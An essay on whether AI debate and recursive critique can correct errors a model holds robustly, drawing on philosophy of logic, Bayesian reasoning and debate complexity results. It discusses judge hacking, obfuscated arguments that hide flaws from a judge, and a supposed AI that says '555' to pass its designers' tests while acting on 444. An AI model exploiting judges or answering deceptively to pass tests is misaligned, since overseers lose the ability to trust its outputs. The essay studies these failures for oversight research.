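# Whether debate or recursive critique can correct robustly held model errors

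## What a robust error is and how debate and critique are meant to correct it

Debate and recursive critique are proposed methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Developers shape much of a model's behaviour by rewarding the outputs that human raters prefer, but this stops working when raters cannot tell a correct output from one that only looks correct. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, calls the problem of giving the right rewards in such cases "scalable oversight". Scalable oversight methods replace a hard question with easier ones that people can answer. A rater might get help from an AI assistant, or read an argument between two AI systems and decide which is right.

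All of these methods depend on someone pointing out a mistake and on the criticism having some effect. For most mistakes, that is reasonable to hope for. The hard case is a mistake held so firmly that the model still makes it after a correct refutation.

### Errors that survive a refutation

An error is a false belief or a faulty habit of reasoning, such as cancelling a factor without checking that it isn't zero. Talk of a model's "beliefs" needs some working test, and the usual one is consistency. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, put 300 questions to four language models, five times each, and took each model's most frequent answer as its stance. They then reworded the questions and threw out every one on which any model wavered, which left 145. (These were moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, with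 no answer key, but the same test works for matters of fact.)

A robust error is one that a model keeps when someone asks again, tells the model to reflect, or shows it a correct refutation. Researchers sometimes study such errors by deliberately putting a false belief, called an implanted belief, into a model.

A sound refutation is an argument with true premises and valid steps showing that a claim is false. It can be sound without persuading its audience. The standard example concerns the belief that 0.999…, with the nines going on forever, is less than 1. If x is this number, then 10x is 9.999…, which is 9 + x. Subtracting x from both sides gives 9x = 9, so x = 1.

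In *Does 0.999… Really Equal 1?*, Norton and Baldwin (2012) describe a student who reproduced this proof and found no mistake in it, but wrote to an online help service, "I can't logically believe this is true". The Math Doctors' *Frequently Questioned Answers* reprints a 1996 letter from a teacher who gave a class two arguments for the equality. The students still refused to believe it and asked the teacher to consult a higher authority.

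Most students accept that 1/3 is 0.333…, and multiplying by three gives 1 = 0.999…. Some who doubt that 0.999… equals 1 then decide that perhaps 0.333… isn't 1/3 after all. Another argument is that two different numbers must have a third between them, and nothing fits between 0.999… and 1. Some students reply that a decimal with infinitely many nines and then another digit fits there. In each case the student gives up a premise and keeps the belief. Logic alone can't rule this out, because a valid argument shows only that its premises and the denial of its conclusion cannot all be true together.

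The students also have some reason for their doubt. As Norton and Baldwin explain, mathematicians have built a consistent number system, the hyperreals, which contains infinitely small quantities and in which 0.999… need not equal 1. The hyperreals lack the Archimedean property of the real numbers, which says that for any positive number r, however small, some whole number N makes N × r greater than 1. Since 0.999… ordinarily names a real number, the students' belief is false and the refutation is sound. But a complete refutation has to rely on the Archimedean property, which a doubting student may never have considered, let alone accepted.

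A robust error differs from a lie because the model believes what it says. Rewarding honesty may help against lies, but it does nothing for a model that is sincerely wrong, since its honest answer is the wrong one. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the output of AI agents doing safety research could contain systematic errors that nobody notices, even if no agent attempts sabotage.

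Random slips are much easier to correct. Asking the model the same question several times, or asking it to check its work, removes many of them. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) sorted the mistakes of several language models by type and found that 62% of GPT-3.5's were calculation slips, against 22% for a stronger DeepSeek model, which more often set up the problem wrongly or made errors in logic. Over three rounds of reflection, GPT-3.5's correction rate rose to 68%, while DeepSeek's stayed at 20% after the first round. The models are old, and there are too few of them to establish that stronger models generally make deeper mistakes. But the results fit the idea that rereading catches bad arithmetic and does much less to fix a bad approach.

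### Debate, consultancy, critique and recursive oversight

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a zero-sum game for training AI systems. Two debaters see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A judge then decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. Their example is a choice of holiday. Alice says Alaska, Bob says Bali, Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge sees only the one line of argument that two strong opponents picked out, not every consideration that bears on the choice. The proposal assumes that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues also prove guarantees for an idealised version. In the original game both sides may give the same answer, but most later experiments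 assign them opposing answers, and "debate" now usually refers to this version.

To find out whether the opponent adds anything, researchers need a comparison without one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for one answer. That answer is wrong half the time. They meant it as a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, where a rater hears from one source and cannot fully trust it. Their experts were mostly people, many of them competitive debaters, who had read a story that the judge had not. Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. A real assistant may well be right more than half the time, so beating consultancy is weaker evidence for debate than beating a judge working alone.

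A critique is a written account of what is wrong with an output, by the same model, another model or a person. Irving and colleagues derive debate from critique. An answer may have a flaw too subtle for a person to spot, so one could train a system to point out flaws. But the criticism may itself be flawed, and so may the objection to it, and continuing this exchange produces a debate. The effect of a critique depends heavily on who receives it. A judge has to find it convincing, but if it goes back to the model that made the mistake, with a request to revise, the model that holds the error has to accept the refutation.

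Recursive oversight stacks such help in layers, with AI assistance at each level checked by AI assistance at the next. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) sets out an influential version called recursive reward modelling. A person trains a first agent on tasks they can evaluate directly. That agent then helps the person evaluate a second agent on a harder task, and so on up. To train a system that writes novels, for instance, the person would rely on assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop, all of which are easier than writing the book. The scheme requires that evaluation be easier than production at every level and that the division into smaller jobs leave nothing out. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose the division while another looks for gaps in it. They leave open whether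 a lower agent's mistakes grow as they pass upward or whether training can damp them. That question is central for robust errors, since an assistant with a blind spot will not report the mistakes that fall inside it.

### Where the error sits

An error can sit in a debater, in the judge, or in the model under training.

Carro and colleagues observe that a debater that sincerely believes the false claim it argues for could argue as well as its opponent, which undermines the assumption that lies are harder to defend than to refute. The problem is worse if the debater on the true side has the same false belief, because then the refutation may never come up. This could happen when both debaters are copies of one network, as Irving and colleagues recommend to keep the sides equally strong, because the copies start out with the same mistakes. Mistakes that several models or judges tend to make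 on the same questions are called correlated errors. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* lists shared weights, shared data and similar training among the reasons to expect more of them from AI systems than from people.

An error in the judge is a different problem, and a debater who knows the truth doesn't necessarily solve it. Irving and colleagues worried about this from the start, asking whether any argument can help if the opposing debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. Carro, Mester and colleagues designed the experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) around that question. They recorded what judges believed before the debate so they could have about half start out wrong. For example, a judge who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will be inclined to accept a false account of American policy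 towards them.

A systematic judge error is one that the judge makes predictably on some kind of question. Confirmation bias is a likely source, and Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can produce such errors. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), a post from UK AISI, explains that collecting enough human answers averages out random noise, but systematic errors can be avoided only by asking different questions. Debaters trained against such a judge may also learn to exploit its errors, which researchers call judge hacking.

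Debate is meant to correct the model under training, which is usually also the debater, by changing its weights, without having to persuade it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes how the judge's verdict becomes a reward, which reinforcement learning uses to make winning answers more likely and losing answers less likely. After training, the model can answer without debating. A model could therefore reject every argument in the transcript and still come out of training with a different answer, though whether training on verdicts really removes robust errors is an empirical question. The correction depends on the judge, so Buhl and colleagues list sufficiently reliable human input among their key assumptions. Even then, they hope only to set an upper bound on how often the trained system errs.

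### Finding, acceptance and change

Correction can be split into steps. A debater or critic finds the refutation, the judge accepts it, and the change reaches the model and lasts. These steps simplify real training runs, but they help keep track of what each experiment measured.

Even capable debaters can fail to find a refutation of a false claim. An obfuscated argument, for example, is a false argument split into so many hard steps that the opponent cannot find the flaw, even knowing that there is one. If a debater does find a refutation, the judge may not accept it, whether because the judge rejects a premise, cannot follow the argument, or already believed the opposite and does not change their mind. Even if the judge accepts the refutation, the model may keep its error because nobody trained it on the verdict, or training may change the model without correcting the error. *Stable but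 Wrong* (2026) describes a model that explored an environment by itself and mistakenly ranked a broad, accessible region above a narrow, remote one. Retraining the model with additional true observations from a few new places did not by itself fix the ranking. Correction depended on whether the new observations directly challenged the mistake.

Now put numbers on the steps. These are invented, and measure nothing. Say the chance that a debater finds the refutation is 0.9. Given that it does, the judge accepts it with probability 0.6. Given acceptance, the model changes and stays changed with probability 0.5. Then

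P(correction) = 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.27.

Each number after the first is conditional on the steps before it, so multiplying them does not assume that the steps are independent. A flawless debater would raise the total only to 1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, while flawless training would raise it to 0.9 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.54. The product can never exceed its smallest factor, and it is zero if any factor is zero. If the judge will never grant a premise that the refutation needs, the total is 1 × 0 × 1 = 0 even with flawless debaters and training. The first factor is zero when both debaters share a blind spot. The last is zero when an experiment ends with the judge's verdict, without training the model on it, even if every verdict was right.

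The outcome can be worse than a product of zero, because the product counts only successes, while training also acts on wrong verdicts. If judges side with the false answer in, say, 60% of debates on some kind of question, that answer earns more reward than the true one and training reinforces it.

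## Philosophical arguments on whether a capable reasoner can stay wrong

One might hope that a very capable reasoner would accept a sound refutation, and would probably catch most of its own mistakes before an opponent did. Only weak models would then have robust errors, and debate would work best on the systems that people find hardest to supervise. Philosophers have argued about versions of this hope since the nineteenth century, mostly without AI in mind. Their arguments don't establish how often real models stay wrong, but they are more useful for working out which errors a good reasoner would struggle to keep and which it could keep indefinitely.

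### Carroll's regress

In Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise said to Achilles* (1895), Achilles tries to get a tortoise to accept one small step of geometry. The step has two premises and a conclusion:

- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are both equal to the same thing.
- Z: Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B, but doesn't accept that Z must be true if they are. It challenges Achilles to use logic to force it to accept Z. Achilles asks it to grant a further premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C once Achilles has written it in his notebook, but still doesn't accept Z. It also grants the next premise Achilles needs, D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Achilles says that Logic would now "take you by the throat", and the Tortoise asks him to write that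 down too, as E. When the narrator returns some months later, they have reached a thousand and one steps, with several million to go.

Achilles keeps supplying premises, but the Tortoise already has all the premises it needs. It lacks the disposition to infer the conclusion from premises like these, and another premise can't supply that disposition. Believing that a rule is valid is different from reasoning by it. Devitt and Roberts (2023), in *Changing Our Logic*, illustrate the difference with machines. A mechanical calculator adds by an algorithm built into its mechanism, without storing a statement of the algorithm. A modern computer stores its programs, but it can run them only because its hardware follows other rules that aren't in the program; if every rule needed another stored rule to apply it, the computer could never start.

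The Tortoise's failure is stranger than that of the students who doubt that 0.999… equals 1, because the Tortoise rejects no premise. The students keep their belief by rejecting one, so a teacher can at least find out which one it is and argue for it.

Language models routinely draw simple inferences, so they are not much like the Tortoise. But a model can reason well in general and still tend to make a particular mistake. It might state correctly that nobody may divide by zero, and then cancel a factor that could be zero. A critic can get the model to agree with the rule without changing how it does algebra.

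### The adoption problem

Saul Kripke turned Carroll's story into an argument about whether people can change the logic they use. He was arguing against W. V. O. Quine, who held that the laws of logic are open to revision in light of experience, much like the laws of physics. Hilary Putnam had proposed such a revision in 1968, with a "quantum logic" meant to resolve problems in the foundations of quantum mechanics. Kripke (2024), in *The Question of Logic*, replies that people cannot adopt a logic the way they adopt a scientific theory, because they already need logic to formulate and assess any theory. Romina Padró (now publishing as Romina Birman) named this the adoption problem.

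In *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic*, Fairbank and Hlobil (2025) adapt Kripke's example. In their version, a reasonable, cooperative person cannot reason by universal instantiation, the rule that leads from "all Fs are G" and "this is an F" to "this is G". She believes that all ravens are black. A teacher shows her a closed box with a raven inside, and she doesn't know whether the raven is black. The teacher then tells her that every universal statement implies each of its instances. She trusts the teacher and believes this, but she still doesn't know whether the raven is black.

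If someone who can't perform universal instantiation is told that every universal statement implies its instances, she can't use what she has learned. To apply it to "all ravens are black," she would have to reason that this sentence implies its instances because it is a universal statement. That inference is itself a case of universal instantiation, so hearing the rule can't teach her to reason by it.

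Fairbank and Hlobil analyse the problem as a clash between four claims:

- Adopting a rule rationally means starting to reason by it because one has accepted it.
- Accepting a rule changes how someone reasons only by giving them a premise for a further inference.
- For some basic rules, that further inference uses the very same rule.
- People can rationally adopt any rule of logic, however basic.

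These claims cannot all be true, and philosophers disagree about which to drop. Besson denies that the further inference needs the same rule, because she thinks a learner only has to recognise a pattern and substitute into it. Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the 'Adoption Problem' and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, deny that the rule has to serve as a premise. They still conclude that nobody can freely adopt certain basic rules, because a teacher cannot state those rules without using the words whose logic the learner lacks.

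Devitt and Roberts object to the demand that accepting a rule of inference be enough to adopt it, and their answer is the most relevant to training AI. They treat inference as a skill, like the Fosbury Flop, a high-jump technique that people have to practise and can't learn just by memorising instructions. Devitt at first thought that the learner, whom Padró calls Harry, could practise universal instantiation by himself, but Roberts convinced him otherwise. If Harry tells himself simply to infer instances, he will do it at random, regardless of what he wants to know. If he tells himself to do it whenever he wants to know about some F and believes that all Fs are G, he has to apply a general, conditional instruction to a particular case, which takes more or less the reasoning he lacks.

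A coach gets around this problem by giving Harry simple orders at the right moments. When Harry believes that all the animals in a film talk and that Alex is an animal in the film, the coach tells him to infer that Alex talks. After many such examples, Harry starts making these inferences without the coach. Devitt and Roberts accept that this process is mostly not rational, even though Harry's decision to go through it is rational.

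Training a model on a judge's verdicts is much like coaching Harry, since it can change what the model does without first getting the model to agree. Showing the model a critique and asking for a revision is more like telling Harry the rule. However, Harry's coach already knows which inferences are good, while a judge might share the model's bad habit and so reinforce it.

But the adoption problem concerns only acquiring new rules, as Fairbank and Hlobil note, and a robust error is often a bad rule that the model already has and needs to drop. Devitt and Roberts think that telling people about bad rules helps somewhat. People who learn that they tend to ignore base rates (how common something is to begin with) try to stop, and sometimes succeed. For deductive logic, Devitt and Roberts rely mostly on anecdote, such as students who say that a logic course improved their reasoning. So Kripke's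 argument shows that accepting a critique isn't enough by itself for the most basic rules, but it leaves open whether a critique can fix a bad habit.

### Blind reasoning

If people don't get their basic rules from arguments, what entitles them to use those rules? Paul Boghossian takes up this question in his half of *Blind Reasoning* (2003), a symposium with Williamson. His example is modus ponens, the rule that leads from "p" and "if p then q" to "q". He believes that if today is the 20th, the pianist Martha Argerich is playing at Carnegie Hall. He sees from the calendar that today is the 20th and concludes that she is playing. Boghossian asks why he now has good reason to believe this conclusion.

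One answer is that the inference only needs to be valid. Boghossian objects using Fermat's last theorem. Suppose someone knows that x, y, z and n are positive whole numbers and that n is greater than 2, and immediately concludes that xⁿ + yⁿ does not equal zⁿ. Andrew Wiles proved that this inference never fails, but someone who makes it without any idea of a proof has just made a lucky guess.

One could also require the reasoner to be able to see, on reflection, that the premises support the conclusion, but this leads back to Carroll's regress. Suppose Boghossian knows that every inference by modus ponens is valid. To apply this to the concert inference, he has to reason that it is an inference by modus ponens and is therefore valid, which itself uses modus ponens. Because the demand for prior insight can never be fully met, Boghossian concludes that some inferences must be "blind but blameless",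 meaning that a reasoner may make them without first having a justification for making them.

Boghossian suggests that the inferences a person can blamelessly make without first checking them are those they have to make in order to have a concept at all. Someone with no tendency to reason by modus ponens arguably doesn't have the concept "if", so nobody can blame them for failing to check the rule before using it. But some concepts come with bad inferences. The philosopher Michael Dummett's example is "boche", an abusive word for Germans. To have the concept, a person has to infer that someone is boche because they are German, and that they are cruel because they are boche. Boghossian answers that a good concept, such as "neutrino", leaves open whether anything falls under it, so people who disagree about neutrinos can still share the concept.

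This part of his account has met serious objections. Williamson, in his half of the symposium, replies that someone who understands a word for a concept can have that concept while rejecting the inferences supposedly essential to it. Schechter and Enoch, in *Meaning and Justification*, argue that facts about meaning cannot be the fundamental reason why people are justified in using modus ponens. Boghossian himself writes in *What is inference?* (2012) that a correct understanding of inference threatens to undermine his concept-based account.

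His negative point, that a reasoner has to start with some dispositions it has not checked, is harder to reject. The word "boche" suggests how an error among them could go unnoticed. Someone who uses the concept can carefully check whether cruelty follows from being boche and find that it does, because that inference is part of the concept. To correct the mistake, they have to give up or rebuild the concept, which is a bigger change than giving up one belief.

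### Arguments that compel every mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, makes the more general claim in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008) that no argument would persuade every possible mind: "compulsion is not a property of arguments, it is a property of minds". In his example, a transistor in one mind outputs +3 volts at the moment the mind accepts some argument. An engineer could build an almost identical system in which a little grey man climbs out of a trapdoor under the transistor at that moment and sets the output to −3 volts, so this mind rejects the argument. Nothing in physics rules out the second system, and an engineer could do the same for any other argument.

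Yudkowsky supports this with a counting argument. If a trillion bits are enough to specify a mind, there are 2 to the power of a trillion possible specifications, and a claim about every mind has that many chances to be false. Discussions of his argument's conclusion often concern morality, but the later post *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* interprets him as also meaning mathematics and science.

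One objection is that AI systems will not be picked at random from all possible minds. Quintin Pope, in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, expects them to occupy only a small part of that space, as people do. Minds also have to function. A mind that wants to live, knows that a drink is poisoned and still concludes that it should drink it will soon die. There may well be arguments, at least in mathematics, that all minds able to cope with a moderately complicated world accept.

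These are good objections to treating the grey man as a forecast, but they don't show that soundness alone makes an argument persuasive to every mind. A mind can also function very well when its grey man blocks arguments only on a topic that rarely matters. So whether a model accepts a sound refutation depends on what its training has produced.

### How confidence blunts a refutation

If a reasoner starts out confident enough, it can resist refutations by following the rules of probability correctly. It doesn't have to be missing a rule or contain a strange device, as the earlier reasoners did.

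Suppose a reasoner gives odds of a million to one that some claim of its own is right. An opponent then produces a refutation, and the reasoner can't find anything wrong with it. If the claim is wrong, the reasoner would have expected a refutation to look this persuasive with probability 0.9. If the claim is right, it would have expected this with probability 0.6, since a clever opponent can often make a good-looking case against the truth. Bayes's rule says to multiply the odds by 0.6/0.9, or 2/3. After n independent refutations, all persuasive,

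odds that the claim is right = 1,000,000 × (2/3)ⁿ.

| Persuasive refutations | Odds that the claim is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 to 1 |
| 10 | about 17,300 to 1 |
| 20 | about 300 to 1 |
| 34 | 1.03 to 1 |
| 35 | 0.69 to 1 |

The reasoner needs 35 refutations before it considers the claim more likely wrong than right, assuming all of them persuade. By its own estimates, a refutation fails to persuade with probability 0.1 if the claim is wrong and 0.4 if it is right. Each failure therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is right by 4, which more than cancels three successes. If the claim is wrong and one refutation in ten fails, the reasoner needs about 60 on average. These counts also assume that the refutations are independent. Thirty-five versions of the same objection, from copies of one model, might be little more evidence than a single refutation.

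If the reasoner instead thinks that a persuasive refutation has probability 0.9 whether the claim is right or wrong, each one multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.9 = 1, so the reasoner's confidence in the claim stays the same however many it hears.

It is partly reasonable for a judge or debater to keep believing a claim when an opponent attacks it, even if this looks stubborn. An opponent with an assigned side will argue against the claim whether or not it is true, so the attack alone is no evidence against it. If the opponent is also good at making falsehoods sound plausible, a convincing-sounding attack is little evidence either. Only the content of the argument can provide useful evidence.

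The content of an argument can be strong evidence against a confidently held claim. Suppose the claim is that 91 is prime, again held at odds of a million to one, and the opponent points out that 7 × 13 = 91. If 91 were prime, the reasoner could find this correct only by making a mistake in a simple multiplication. Say the chance of finding it correct is one in ten million if the claim is true and 0.9 if it is false. Then this one refutation moves the odds from a million to one in favour to nine to one against. Unlike in the first example, the reasoner can check the step, and such a check would rarely succeed if the claim were true.

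So a Bayesian reasoner's mistake, if it makes one, lies in what it assumes before the debate. It may have no good grounds for odds of a million to one. Or it may dismiss checkable arguments along with rhetoric, on the theory that a clever opponent can make anything look right. (An ideal Bayesian would never need to hear about 7 × 13 at all, because standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical truth. Real reasoners don't, and for them an argument can be news.)

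### An AI that believes 222 + 222 = 555

Yudkowsky's *AGI ruin* (2022) explains why he expects advanced AI to be lethal. In the comments, he recalled once asking people why it would be hard to make an AGI that believed 222 + 222 = 555. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system about as capable as people at most kinds of intellectual work.) Other commenters tried to answer him.

Several of them argued that believing 222 + 222 = 555 would create contradictions throughout arithmetic. By ordinary addition, 223 + 223 is 446. But it is also 222 + 222 + 1 + 1, which would now be 555 + 2, or 557. If 446 equals 557, subtracting 446 from both sides gives 0 = 111, and dividing by 111 gives 0 = 1. Every number then equals every other, and arithmetic is useless.

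An engineer could avoid the contradiction by redefining "+" with a special exception for 222. But then "+" no longer means addition, and a system that has to add things will need a different operation, which it could easily find. To add 222 and 222, it might multiply both by four, add 888 and 888 to get 1,776, and divide by four to get 444, leaving the exception in place but unused.

One commenter argued that a capable AI presumably has some process that detects failed predictions and changes whatever led to them. It also needs to find general patterns and check that they are consistent with each other. At some point it will put 222 objects next to 222 others and count them. It will also notice that 111 + 111 is 222 and that four 111s make 444. To preserve the false belief, its designers would have to protect the belief from all these processes, and then keep the same processes from undoing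 that protection.

The same commenter suggested a different outcome, in which the AI works out the correct sum and also learns that people want to hear "555". It treats the question as a memory test with a silly answer, says "555" every time, and plans its actions using 444. It would pass all its designers' tests without holding the belief. Another commenter asked whether an AI with the belief would think that Alice and Bob have 555 apples between them if each has 222. This is a better test than asking for the sum alone, since it begins to distinguish a memorized answer from a belief the AI uses in its reasoning. Rewording a question, as Carro and colleagues did to find out what models believe, helps for the same reason. But an AI that has learned thoroughly when to say "555" could give that answer about the apples too, and then only its actions would show that it doesn't believe it.

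One commenter in the thread disagreed that the task would be hard, and had written a paper on how easy it would be for anyone who already had the technology to build an AGI.

Yudkowsky has said that a superintelligence believing 2 + 2 = 5 could be built in principle. He imagines that someone could write one using a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple methods that reliably work. This doesn't contradict the question about 222 + 222, because something that is possible with a century of extra knowledge can still be very hard for anyone today.

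A commenter who found the remark horrifying described what a mind that believed 2 + 2 = 5 would be like. It could never rely on that belief in a calculation, because the answer would come out wrong, so it would always have to use other facts instead. When it examined its own thinking, it would have to overlook these detours or have some false reason for approving of them, and that reason would get mixed up with its other beliefs. It would also have to keep the belief when a whole community of minds pointed out the error, either by arguing back or by dodging the subject, while otherwise reasoning superbly. If all this could be stable, the commenter added, then human rationality depends on a lucky starting point, and someone who started from the wrong self-reinforcing error could never correct it.

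These difficulties don't prove that no system could sustain the error, but they do make one kind of stable error look odd. To avoid calculating 2 + 2 directly every time, some part of the system has to keep track of where the direct calculation fails. The system therefore already has most of the truth about 2 + 2 and is using it, whatever answer it gives. The value of a community of minds depends on who is in it, since copies of the same system would all protect the error in the same way.

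### What coherence can and cannot correct

People who expect the AI to end up with 444 are relying on coherence, the way beliefs support and constrain one another. The philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson give reasons to think that coherence is weaker than these people assume, but stronger than Yudkowsky's remark might suggest.

Quine argued in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951) that beliefs face experience together, as a web. When experience conflicts with the web, something has to change, but logic alone doesn't determine what. A reasoner can keep any statement by making drastic enough changes elsewhere. Suppose the AI counts its two piles of 222 apples together and gets 444. It can keep 222 + 222 = 555 by deciding that it miscounted, or that 111 apples vanished when the piles met. Quine thought even the laws of logic could be revised in this way. Someone who believes all ravens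 are black and then sees what looks like a white one could in theory give up universal instantiation, though, as Devitt and Roberts say, she surely shouldn't. Boghossian and Wright think Quine's claim about basic logical principles needs a significant qualification, partly because a reasoner has to use logic to carry out the revision.

On this view, a mind that believes 2 + 2 = 5 is possible, and coherence will not force it to change. But the view also suggests roughly how much the belief would interfere with the mind's other reasoning. An AI can explain away one count with little effect on anything else. If it has to explain away every count, it comes to distrust its ability to count anything, and then it can no longer manage a warehouse or check a proof. Any pressure to do such work accurately is therefore also pressure to give up the false belief.

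Davidson argued that error requires a background of true belief. His example was ancient people who thought the earth was flat. For this to be a false belief about the earth, they must have had many true beliefs that identified the earth as what they were thinking about. If what someone calls "the earth" has almost nothing in common with the real one, an interpreter has no good reason to say that they are wrong about the earth rather than thinking about something else.

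Applied to arithmetic, Davidson's argument favours those who expect the error to reduce to a mere formula. A system that gives 555 for 222 + 222, and adjusts every neighbouring sum to match, is no longer mistaken about addition, because it is using "+" for some other operation. The argument also limits how far Yudkowsky's example of the grey men can be extended. Although one trapdoor leaves only one odd gap, a mind with a trapdoor under every transistor would have nothing that anyone could sensibly call a belief. However, Davidson's argument only requires most of a mind's beliefs to be true, so it doesn't rule out any particular mistake.

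Together, these arguments suggest that pressure for coherence can dislodge an error when the error is connected to many other beliefs and the reasoner often acts on it. False arithmetic is the clearest case, because it keeps producing predictions, some of them fail, and repairing the damage each time takes more work than giving up the belief. For the same reason, an implanted belief that contradicts basic knowledge should be hard to keep. Even then, the reasoner may stop acting on the error but continue to state it. Any reward for stating the error would also counteract the pressure for coherence.

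Coherence does very little to correct an isolated error. A model that has the wrong year for a minor treaty can reason perfectly and never run into a conflict. But because no other beliefs support the wrong year, a single archival document might be enough to correct it, provided that someone finds the document and the model isn't wildly overconfident. Debate is useful here because the opponent can supply a fact that the model would not have found alone.

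Errors about the standards of evidence are harder to correct, because a reasoner checking its beliefs for coherence relies on its own idea of what conflicts with what. Gilbert Harman held that people may keep the beliefs and methods they start with until some conflict turns up. Boghossian replies that talk of coherence is empty until someone has settled which inferences are valid. A reasoner with a faulty rule for spotting conflicts can check all its beliefs and find no conflict. The Bayesian that expects persuasive refutations with probability 0.9 either way is also perfectly coherent. Some human delusions may owe part of their strength to a similar fault in how people weigh evidence.

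More argument doesn't obviously help in such a case, because the reasoner will judge the new argument by the standard in dispute. Devitt and Roberts are more hopeful. They borrow an image that Quine took from Otto Neurath, of sailors who rebuild their ship at sea, replacing any plank while standing on the others. In the same way, a reasoner can often use some of its rules to assess another. Scientists have used their old methods to discover that newer methods work better, and then switched. But this works only if the reasoner can accept evidence against the faulty standard while still using it. A reasoner that overrates small samples can learn that it does so by running a large study, unless it also discounts all criticism of its own judgment.

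## What the mathematics of debate guarantees and which errors it assumes away

A reasoner with a faulty standard of evidence may never accept a refutation, but in a debate the judge decides. Computer scientists have proved that, under certain conditions, the judge reaches the right answer even when the debaters know far more. But the theorems assume idealised debaters and judges, and those assumptions often rule out robust errors.

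### A weak judge and two strong debaters

The theorems treat the judge as a computer program that must finish in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps may grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. The debaters are much more powerful programs. Every question has a yes-or-no answer. Alice gives an answer and Bob disputes it.

Irving and colleagues worked out which questions such a judge can decide with the debaters' help. Alone, the judge can decide only what it can compute in polynomial time. If Alice may show it a solution, it can also handle problems like large sudoku puzzles, where a solution may be hard to find but is easy to check. If Bob may reply, the judge can decide even harder questions, because Alice then wins only if she can say something Bob has no good answer to. Each further turn extends the range, and if the number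 of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal debaters allow the judge to decide any question in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They include finding the winner of a Go game of limited length under perfect play.

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. Bob objects, so Alice has to say how many primes lie in each half of the range, and her two numbers must add up to 26. She says 15 below 50, which is right, and 11 from 50 to 99, which is one too many. Bob challenges the 11, Alice splits that range in half, and so on. Whenever Alice defends a total that is too high, at least one of its two parts must also be too high. After six splits, she has to claim that 91 is prime. The judge only has to check her additions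 and notice that 91 is 7 × 13.

Doubling the range adds only one split. There are more than 10³⁰ numbers of up to 100 binary digits, but about 100 splits would settle a dispute about how many of them are prime. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) similarly finds that, for debates in general, about 20 queries by the judge are enough when the input is a million bits long.

### What "optimal" rules out

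Bob challenged the right half every time because he could count the primes himself. The theorem assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, so they can always do such calculations and find a winning move if one exists.

Suppose both debaters believe that 91 is prime, as two copies of one network easily might. Alice sincerely reports 26 primes. Bob also counts 26, so he has nothing to object to, and nobody asks the judge about 91, though it could have corrected the mistake in seconds. If the rules force Bob to object anyway, he doesn't know which half to challenge. Choosing at random, he would reach 91 one time in 64.

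The PSPACE theorem assumes that the debaters share no blind spots, so it doesn't show that debate can correct such blind spots. In the terms used earlier, it sets the probability of finding the refutation to one.

The mathematics also doesn't establish whether training produces optimal debaters. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies, and they knew of no theory explaining why self-play should converge to optimal play. In one possible failure they describe, both agents become honest and gradually forget how to expose lies because there are none to expose. One of them then goes back to lying and wins for a while.

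### Obfuscated arguments

Even without a shared blind spot, debaters with limited computing power can lose to obfuscated arguments, whose flaws they cannot find. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this kept happening in debates they ran between people, many of which were about physics problems.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. A fast test shows that the number is composite without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can deny this by picking a number X and claiming both that no prime factor is smaller than X and that none is larger. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which one, and to keep choosing correctly as the dishonest debater splits the ranges further. There is no known efficient way to factor it.

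Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge for long, since the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than running the test. They were more worried about the arguments in their physics debates, and they give a recipe for building them. The debater picks a sub-claim related to the answer they are defending, one that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The sub-claim has to be substantial enough that, if it is false, assuming it helps support the answer. The debater then defends the sub-claim in the same way, and keeps repeating this step. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough plausible falsehoods to prove almost anything.

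The recipe doesn't require the debater to know which sub-claims are false, so a model that believes a false claim could produce an obfuscated argument for it by accident.

Suppose such an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is false. Bob can only tell the judge that each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, but a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument of the same length. A judge who checks one random step will find no error in the sound argument and will miss the error in the flawed one 999 times out of 1,000.

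The judge can't simply reject long arguments, because honest ones are often long. An expert may know something from years of practice and have to explain it to a layperson in a way that doesn't resemble how they learned it. One honest argument that Barnes and Christiano mapped out had about 30 claims with less than half of it expanded. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to side with the honest debater on it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if a random search would turn up a flaw if the conclusion were wrong, either because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws to overturn it.

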